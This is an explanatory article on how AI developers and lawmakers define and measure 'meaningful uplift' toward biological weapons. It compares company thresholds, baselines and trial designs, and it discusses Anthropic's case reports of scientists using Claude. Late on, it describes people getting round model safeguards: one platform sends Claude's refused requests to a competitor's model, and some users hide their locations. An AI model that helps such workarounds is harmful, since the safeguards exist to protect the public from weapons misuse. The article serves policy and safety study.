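# Meaningful Uplift in AI Biorisk: How Thresholds Are Set and Judged

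## What uplift means and what a threshold is for

In debates about AI and biological weapons, uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what that person could do without it. Since late 2023, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety frameworks that set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond to bad results. Every framework published by July 2025 covers biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Companies usually promise that if a model would give significant uplift to someone trying to make a biological weapon, they will examine it more closely and put stronger safeguards around it.

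That condition stopped being hypothetical in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, recounts that several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. How much help counts has therefore become a practical question.

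Uplift is the difference between how well people do with a model and how well they do without it, so testing the model alone can't measure it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for at least three conditions in any experiment: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model working by itself, and people working with the model. The first condition is the baseline, and which tools to include in it is disputed. The second is a check, because if the model's unaided answer is as good as the assisted people's, they may have done little more than pass on its work.

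A biology test score measures only what a model can do by itself. These scores have risen a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result doesn't show how much further a person would get by asking o3. Some people could have found the same answer online, and others may not know which question to ask or may be unable to carry out the advice at a laboratory bench. A score can also understate how much a model helps, since a person who catches the model's mistakes may get further than either would alone.

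Researchers have not agreed on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes contradictory uses of the term among leading organisations. RAND, a policy research organisation, counts any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, without considering human performance. The word also implies improvement, although a trial can find that people do worse with a model because it misled them or wasted their time.

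Uplift is also different from the risk of an attack. Risk depends as well on how many people try, whether they get through the parts a model cannot help with, and how much harm a success would do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes a similar point in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It says that a dangerous capability does not guarantee a harmful outcome but is a reason to look more closely. A model that doubled every amateur's chances would change nothing if no amateur tried, while a small gain for one capable and determined group could matter much more.

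### One gain, two numbers

In an invented example, 2 of every 100 people who attempt a difficult laboratory task with only the internet to help them succeed, compared with 4 of every 100 who also have a model. The gain can correctly be described as two percentage points or as a doubling, but the two descriptions leave very different impressions.

An increase can be large by one measure and small by the other. A rise from 40% to 42% is again two percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.05. Going from 0.01% to 0.02% also doubles the success rate, but adds only one success per 10,000 attempts.

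Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio. They define U as performance with the model divided by performance without it, so a U of 1 means no gain and a U of 5 means performance is five times as high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same ratio for cyberattacks, with probability of success as the measure of performance. A ratio has no units, so in principle researchers can use it to compare very different tasks. But U is 2 whether graders give an assisted plan twice the marks or assisted people succeed twice as often in a laboratory, and the first doesn't guarantee the second.

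Another problem arises when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the formula then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. But in a small trial, people with some ability may all fail by chance. If each of ten people has a 5% chance of succeeding, all ten will fail about 60% of the time. One lucky success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite.

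Whether uplift is measured in relative or absolute terms affects which groups look worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that states and well-equipped groups may get less relative uplift because they start from a high level. Yet even a modest improvement could count for more in absolute terms when the people using it are specialists with good equipment. In invented numbers again, a skilled team that goes from 40% to 50% improves by a factor of 1.25, while amateurs who go from 2% to 4% improve by a factor of two. A developer who looks only at the ratio will worry about the amateurs, even though the skilled team gained ten percentage points and the amateurs gained two.

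### Where in an attack the help would fall

A biological attack happens in stages, and a model may help with some stages but not others. In broad terms, an attacker would have to form a plan, acquire materials and equipment, produce the weapon and release it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 issue brief, follows much the same order in its list of abilities for developers to test. The list also includes a model's ability to carry out biological research on its own, which could affect several stages.

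Planning mainly needs information, which language models supply most readily. Acquisition also needs some information, along with money, access to a laboratory, and materials that governments regulate. Production depends most on equipment and practised skill. Release requires both a plan and the ability to carry it out. The Forum concedes in its brief that information alone may not be enough to meet the practical requirements, and some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still barriers for novices.

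Among other things, novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually learn at the bench and struggle to put into words. Anthropic's example is recognising the subtle visual cues that scientists use to judge how a reaction is going. This is why *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where an AI system enables an untrained person to perform a complex technical task competently, and treats gains in knowledge separately.

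How firm this border is remains disputed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Models can now advise people over video and audio while they work. Anthropic notes that standard laboratory equipment and supplies have also become easier to get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns about using specialised biological software with AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision. The two together may show abilities that neither shows when evaluators test it alone.

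What researchers have measured so far is uneven in roughly the way one would expect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a large gain in information, so large that the tests have little room left to register more, a substantial gain in help with design, and a low and uncertain gain across the whole chain, which does not rise steadily from one model to the next. Even on paper, a model's help can be lopsided. In the chemical part of its evaluation, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports no gain in the scientific quality of people's plans, while the model's help in revising the operational side of existing plans came close to the study's threshold. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

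How much a model's help raises the chance of success depends on which stage of an attempt it helps with. Suppose an attempt has three stages, and the chance of passing each, for someone who has reached it, is 90%, 2% and 10%. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.18%. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to 0.2%. A model that doubled the chance of passing the second stage, the bottleneck where most attempts fail, would raise it to 0.36%. Real attempts are messier because people can try again after a failure, but perfect help with an easy stage may still raise the overall chance less than modest help with a hard one. A high score on planning questions is therefore weak evidence about the whole chain unless planning is where people get stuck.

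### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a point that a developer sets in advance and that requires a decision when crossed. The Forum argued in a more general brief from February 2025, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, that without thresholds companies would tend to decide on safety measures case by case. Its biosafety brief distinguishes four kinds of threshold.

A compute threshold sets a limit on the processing power used to train a model. It is easy to measure, and a developer can apply it before the model exists. But processing power is only a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce a capable model with less of it, so the limit may miss a small model with harmful abilities and cover large ones that have none. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

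A risk threshold defines an unacceptable outcome directly by its likelihood and severity, such as a yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a given number of people. Aviation regulators use this approach and can draw on long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for AI-assisted attacks. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is worth accepting for the technology's benefits, which is not primarily a technical question.

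An outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert creating a biological weapon, and the developer tests how much more achievable the model would make that scenario. This keeps the test focused on the harm, but realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write.

A capability threshold specifies an ability that would be unacceptably dangerous for a model to have without safeguards. Most developers use this kind of threshold. The Forum explains the choice as a compromise, because a model's abilities indicate danger better than processing power does and are easier to measure than risk.

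For biology, the second half of that argument is weaker than the first. The Forum found companies converging on a threshold that is met when a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources they could use. This threshold is about uplift, so it depends on what people can do with the model. Testing what a model knows is fairly easy, but testing what people can do with it requires an experiment with people, and more realistic experiments come closer to what weapons treaties and national security laws forbid. A capability threshold is therefore easy to measure only if the developer uses the model's test score as a proxy for how much the model helps people.

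When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer follows a two-step process that the Forum calls an "if-then" structure. The developer first looks more closely at the risk and may add safeguards. It then judges whether the model, with those safeguards in place, is safe enough to release or train further. If it isn't, the developer may restrict the model or pause work on it. This structure lets a company put off expensive protections until there is some reason for them, while committing in advance to act when that reason appears.

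In 2025, Anthropic added automated filters to its Claude Opus 4 model that check users' inputs and the model's answers and block a narrow class of potentially harmful information. It added them as a precaution, without having shown that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The Forum advises companies to use the shared biological threshold mainly to decide on further assessment and safeguards, so a company that says a model has crossed it is not saying that an attack is likely.

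### The undefined adjective

The thresholds are loosely worded. According to the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief, every threshold it compares describes uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", although the wording it reprints for Meta uses "sufficient", which is no more exact. The Forum writes that because the adjective is undefined, developers must judge how much uplift is acceptable and how much should lead to further analysis or safeguards, which makes it harder to compare companies' decisions. It suggested that a consensus on the meaning of "significant" might be useful. The Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to the end of July 2026, lists no later brief on biosafety thresholds.

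Outside reviewers have made the same complaint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework that relies on "material uplift" and proposes to establish it by comparing people with and without the model. The framework doesn't specify how large the measured difference must be to count as material.

Suppose two developers run the same trial and both see the success rate rise from 2% to 4%. They could reach opposite decisions without breaking their own rules. One could call the doubling meaningful and turn on its safeguards, while the other could call two percentage points immaterial and release the model as it is.

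## How company rules and laws word the threshold

Most companies state their biological threshold in one or two sentences. Few of these statements cover all five things they need to: whom the model would help, what that person could do without it, which weapons count, how much harm those weapons would do, and how much help is enough to cross the threshold.

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to set out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company then chose that point for itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later compared twelve published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. METR added that each policy took its own approach to managing risk.

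Companies revise their wording often, so the dates in the table below matter. Anthropic's two entries come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The rows for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta give the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025 and may be out of date.

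| Company and threshold | Actor | Baseline | Weapon | Severity | Degree of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None named | Non-novel chemical or biological | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example recent PhDs with millions of dollars | The best AI models of 2023 | Novel chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
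| OpenAI, High | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical | None named | "Meaningful" assistance that "enables" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | None named | Novel, or (for a model working alone) regulated or novel | "Highly dangerous", for the expert's weapon | "Enable", or complete the work alone |
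| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | None named | CBRN, in "reference scenarios" | "Severe scale" | "Uplift", with no adjective |
| Amazon | A person who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Any CBRN | None named | "Material" uplift, enough to succeed "reliably" |
| Microsoft, High | An expert, or a medium-skilled person | None named | Novel for the expert, known for the medium-skilled person | None named | "Meaningful" |
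| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or a low-skilled person | None named | Novel for the expert, known for the low-skilled person | "Highly dangerous", for the expert's weapon | "Meaningful" for the expert, "significantly lowers the barriers" for the low-skilled person |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Publicly available research or tools | Complex chemical and biological work | None named | "Sufficient" abilities, used "consistently" |

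OpenAI's wording may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its GPT-6 Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter evidence requirements during training and new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

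### Where the lower thresholds agree

CB-1, OpenAI's High threshold, Amazon's threshold and half of Microsoft's High threshold describe nearly the same event: an amateur using a model to make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds enough overlap among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make a common lower threshold feasible in principle, but warns that the companies so far agree only on phrasing.

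Google DeepMind's threshold fits this group less neatly because it describes the actor's resources but not their education. The same paper takes "low to medium resourced" to imply a similar level of expertise. That is plausible, but money and training don't always go together. For example, a retired virologist working alone, with few resources but a great deal of knowledge, would be covered by Google DeepMind's wording but not by OpenAI's High threshold.

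The companies also define beginners differently. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a novice. Microsoft puts people with a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in its medium-skilled group and has a separate group for people with less skill. Both companies would apply the label High to a model that gives a science graduate meaningful help with a known weapon. If the model could also make such a weapon attainable for someone with little skill, Microsoft would raise it to Critical, while OpenAI would leave it at High.

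The thresholds also differ in how far the novice has to get. OpenAI's requires only that the person be able to create the threat. Anthropic's requires the person to create or obtain the weapon and deploy it, and Amazon's requires the person to produce and deploy it reliably. A model that could take a novice through production but couldn't help with release would reach OpenAI's High threshold, but a strict reader could say it fell short of Anthropic's CB-1 and Amazon's threshold. Requiring deployment makes a threshold harder to reach because each extra stage is another chance to fail.

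When Anthropic rewrote its policy, the new CB-1 threshold left out a test that the earlier wording had described. The Frontier Model Forum recorded that earlier wording in May 2025, when the threshold was called CBRN-3. It covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, including a radiological or nuclear one. Help with any one of these steps could count, and there was no minimum for the harm. For the test, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming that they had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. An evaluator could design a trial from that description.

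Anthropic explains that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its current policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, though Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. This flexibility is useful because a test can become outdated within a few model releases. But at CB-1 the argument has to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, so the standard for the safeguards relies on the same undefined idea of significance as the threshold.

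In May 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources, leading to a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties. By September 2025, it had dropped those qualifiers, and the threshold was whether uplift would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording is closer to a measure of risk, because expected harm depends on the number of attempts and their chance of success as well as how much harm they would do. But Google DeepMind doesn't say how much additional expected harm is too much. On a strict reading, any increase would count as long as the harm was on a severe scale.

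### Taking the words literally

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document that reports the company's safety tests of the model. Anthropic was unusually frank about the weaknesses of its thresholds, judging by the passages quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. It wrote of its CB-1 threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". The paper attributes this difficulty to wording that is too loose.

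The CB-2 threshold then applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross this threshold. But it conceded that Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave significant help to people working on novel weapons, if the words were taken at face value. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

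Read literally, a threshold that requires only significant help to experts will cover most models that are useful for research. A model that summarises papers, repairs analysis code and checks calculations significantly helps almost any team of scientists, whatever they are working on.

Following the published wording would have required Anthropic to treat ordinary research assistance as a sign of a danger worse than a pandemic, and a threshold that many models cross is little use for identifying the dangerous ones. But a company sets a threshold in advance so that it cannot adjust the rule to suit the result. If it applies its intended meaning instead of the published wording, outsiders cannot check the decision without knowing what it intended. Anthropic did at least disclose the mismatch, and it changed the text soon afterwards.

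Version 3.3 of the policy introduced the new wording on 26 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) writes in its version log that the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic compares the model to one of the small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would ordinarily have to recruit to take a novel weapon from design to release. If the team could do the whole job with the model instead, the model has reached the threshold.

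Footnotes explain the terms. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading international programmes. Anthropic says it is interested in the sort of team a real attacker could put together. The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds. "Ordinarily" means in a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic comes closer than the other companies to saying how much help counts. Its threshold requires the model to help a team as much as a specialist the team could not hire. An evaluator can at least imagine this comparison, although nobody could lawfully run it from start to finish, and there are few specialists to compare the model with.

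The revised threshold requires more help from the model but less harm. A model that saved an expert team a year of work would have met the old requirement of significant help, but it would not meet the new one because it would not replace the specialist. The harm must now be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, whereas the old wording required damage "far beyond" it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.8. That fairly describes what Anthropic intended, since it had not applied the old wording literally. But a reader who went by the published text would have put many models above the old threshold, and most of those are probably below the new one.

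### Why the upper thresholds differ

The companies agree most about one scenario, an amateur with a known weapon. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. Several companies also want to know when a model would help experts, but they are concerned about different dangers.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is to carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human involvement, when connected to tools and equipment. This second route doesn't involve uplift, because there is no person whose performance could be compared with and without the model.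 CB-2 has no such route, since Anthropic assumes that a team is using the model. To meet CB-2, the team must also get as far as release, whereas OpenAI's expert only has to develop the threat.

Microsoft divides help for experts into three levels. Some assistance with a known threat is Medium, meaningful uplift with a novel threat is High, and meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous novel threat is Critical. OpenAI's High level does not cover experts or novel threats, so a model that helped an expert with a moderately dangerous new weapon would be High on Microsoft's scale but might not reach either of OpenAI's levels. Google DeepMind has published only one level for CBRN risks, with no equivalent of CB-2 or Critical.

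Anthropic has also changed the expert actor in its upper threshold. In May 2025 the threshold, then called CBRN-4, referred to moderately resourced state programmes. Later versions refer to teams, first moderately resourced and then well-resourced. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* places a state programme with a novel weapon outside the scope of both CB-2 and Critical, so the thresholds for the most dangerous weapons leave out the actors with the most equipment and staff.

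The difficulty is partly that the upper thresholds describe things with little precedent. Evaluators know roughly what a known weapon is when finished and what an amateur would lack, but for a novel one they have to decide how new it must be, how dangerous it must be, and how much of the work the model must do. Each company defines a different one of these most closely. The same paper found that, as of July 2026, OpenAI had not yet put its Critical threshold into practice in its published biological evaluations. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI presented its tests as a way to rule Critical out, which leaves open what result would show that a model had reached it.

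Reaching the upper threshold would also have different consequences. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to share its findings about the most worrying routes with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry tighten security enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally.

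Mismatched thresholds have already led to different outcomes in cybersecurity. In April 2026, evaluators tested two new models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Anthropic was free to take precautions, but the result triggered no commitments in its policy because the company had dropped its cyber category two months earlier.

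### A number behind the adjective

Even the shared lower threshold can be read in very different ways. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes High for not making clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) or 100% of them.

OpenAI does use numbers when it applies the threshold. On 30 October 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology that refuses fewer sensitive questions and is available only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the model with questions about biological risk. A score of 80% on these questions is an indicative mark for High capability. The model scored 78.3% when its most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question was used. To estimate the ability that safety training might be hiding,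 OpenAI then recalculated the score counting every refusal as correct, which raised it to 85.0%.

The model was below the mark by one method and above it by the other. After this adjustment, it passed the marks for High on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it in that category. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure particular abilities and are not a full examination of a model's capacity to cause biological harm. The 80% figure applies to the model's own answers, not to how many novices it would enable, so OpenAI still has not defined "meaningful" uplift.

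### What the laws settle

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and New York's RAISE Act set numerical thresholds for harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* summarises the two laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the $1 billion in damage must come from a single incident.

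These figures specify how severe the harm must be, which most of the company thresholds leave vague, but not how much uplift the model must provide. The only word describing how much the model must contribute is "materially", which is no more exact than Amazon's "material uplift". Suppose an attack would kill 200 people, well above the legal figure, and an amateur has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying it out with a search engine and a 2 in 1,000 chance with a model. The developer still has to decide whether one more success in every 1,000 attempts is a material contribution.

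The laws and the companies also use "catastrophic" for different amounts of harm. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses definitions such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53, California's law, but could fall far short of catastrophic in Anthropic's policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

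The company's own wording still matters in law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared industry standard. This gives published promises some force. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keep at least its current level of protection at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Those protections include automated filters, access controls and security controls, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise that depends on "significant" help, so a company with a vague threshold takes on less legal risk than one with an exact threshold.

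Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, developers should define measurable tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers choose where one tier ends and the next begins, so two companies with measurable tiers could put the boundary for biological uplift in different places.

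Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough, with countries agreeing on standards of evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that no existing law enforces a minimum threshold for all companies, and suggests that the EU code or a successor to SB 53 could be used to enforce one. A common minimum for biology would need a figure for uplift or expected harm as well as a death toll. The paper tried to derive one but found too little evidence to support it.

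## Choosing whom the model helps and what the help is compared with

An evaluator testing for uplift must decide who will use the model and what the comparison group will have instead. Either choice can change the result. If a model raised the success rate of biology graduates from 10% to 30% but left beginners at zero, a developer who tested only beginners would find no uplift. Whether reaching 30% is a large gain for the graduates depends on what they could have done with other tools, which improve every year.

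### Many amateurs or a few experts

The argument for measuring how much a model helps novices is that far more people lack the skill to make a biological weapon than have it, so a model that supplied the skill could greatly enlarge the pool of possible attackers. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view. It attributes the rarity and small scale of past bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology, and expects that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. This view depends on a judgement about motives as well as skill, and not everyone shares it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much debate among experts about how seriously to take the threat of bioterrorism, especially from people acting alone.

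Experts are few, but they need less help than novices. A trained virologist already has practical skills and probably a laboratory, and can often tell when a model's answer is wrong. A model that is far from able to guide a novice through the whole process might still supply the one thing an expert lacks. Experts may therefore reach a dangerous level of ability with an earlier, weaker model than novices would need, and a developer who assesses only novices would notice late.

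Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compared the two groups with a simple mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More*. In the model, an attacker must pass a chain of independent steps. Attackers' "power", roughly their skill and resources, follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the strongest.

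Someone who passes each step with probability *p* passes all *N* steps with probability *p* to the power of *N*, so the chance of finishing depends heavily on the number of steps. The invented figures below compare one attempt each by 10,000 amateurs, who have a 10% chance at every step, with one attempt each by ten expert teams, which have an 80% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 amateurs | Expected successes, ten expert teams |
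|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.4 |

Sandberg and Nelson also found that if an attack happened, the likely perpetrator would be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed for an attack falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

AI could cause the same reversal without removing any steps. Suppose 10,000 amateurs and 10 experts each attempt a four-step chain, and a model doubles the amateurs' chance of success at each step from 10% to 20%. Their expected successes rise from 1 to 16, because the four doublings multiply together. If the same model raises the experts' chance at each step from 80% to 90%, their expected successes rise only from 4.1 to 6.6, so the amateurs replace the experts as the greater danger.

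This depends on the model helping with every step. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on people's success. If only 1 amateur in 1,000 could pass one of the four steps, and the model doubled their chances only at the other three, the expected number of successes among all 10,000 would be just 0.08. So the case for worrying most about novices is much stronger if models can help with the hardest part of the work, which may be the laboratory work.

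Montague (2023) summarises Sandberg and Nelson's paper differently, as an argument that amateurs and disgruntled students collectively pose most of the danger. Judging by the paper's abstract, that is true only when the chain of steps is short. Montague also notes their caveat that one step much harder than the rest might overturn the conclusion about which actors are the greatest threat. The model is therefore more useful for showing what determines which actors are the greatest threat than for identifying them.

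Dividing people into novices and experts is also crude. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Scientists from neighbouring fields may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than basic skills. A trial that counted only successes could miss these gains, because a team that would have succeeded anyway has the same success rate even if the model halves the time it takes.

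The review also separates actors by their situation. People working alone still lack hands-on skill, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to make more use of the same information. Insiders at a laboratory can get round checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. The review recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each relevant group and not extrapolate from one to another. That would require more trials, and specialists are harder to recruit than students.

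### Scientists who already use Claude

Some evidence about trained users now comes from a company's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of working scientists using its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended any harm. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published this kind of evidence before.

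Claude's help varied a lot from case to case. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a project on a virus with pandemic potential. Claude helped plan the study, analyse data, interpret and prioritise experiments, and edit the write-up. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted another user's complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. Two more researchers used Claude for computational work on toxins and presented that work largely as a search for new medicines.

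None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got with a search engine, their colleagues or another company's model, so Anthropic's estimate of limited uplift is a judgement based on reading the conversations. The model's help with the grant application probably saved the applicant a good deal of time, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the work would otherwise have taken or whether the experiments would have succeeded. The cases also don't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

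The estimate of limited uplift also partly reflects Anthropic's safeguards. In the virus case, its filters restricted the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from its weakest class of models. Anthropic believes a more capable model would have helped substantially more. Records of real use cover only the help that got through a company's safeguards, so they can make a capable model look less dangerous than it is.

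The toxin cases are more informative about the choice of actor. Anthropic designed its biological filter to stop novices from getting information that would put known, potentially catastrophic weapons within their reach. The researchers in these cases were specialists working on new molecules, and the filter let most of their work through, as Anthropic intended. The company says it aimed its safeguards mostly at novices because its 2025 models had tested well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It has since restricted a wider range of biological questions on some of them, and it now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

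Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from the cases whether the scientists' research was related to a state weapons programme. Some of the scientists had hidden their locations to use Claude, which Koblentz said might reflect a wish for secrecy or just an effort to get the best tools for their work. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using its models for work with both peaceful and harmful uses, not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The cases are a good reason to measure uplift among experts, but they don't show how large that uplift is.

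In the remaining case, Claude refused requests from a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer built a system that sent such requests to a competitor's model. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which model or whether it answered. If it did answer, Claude's refusal may have made little difference to the scientists. Whether an AI developer should take that into account depends on the baseline it compares its model's help with.

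### A baseline that moves and one that stays put

The main options for the baseline are the tools of 2021, the tools of 2023, today's internet, and today's internet plus rival companies' models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds others, such as the company's own previous model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which type they use. A baseline's date can also mislead readers about its type. The paper gives 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but Anthropic's upper threshold assumes the comparison group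 has the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, by contrast, predates ChatGPT.

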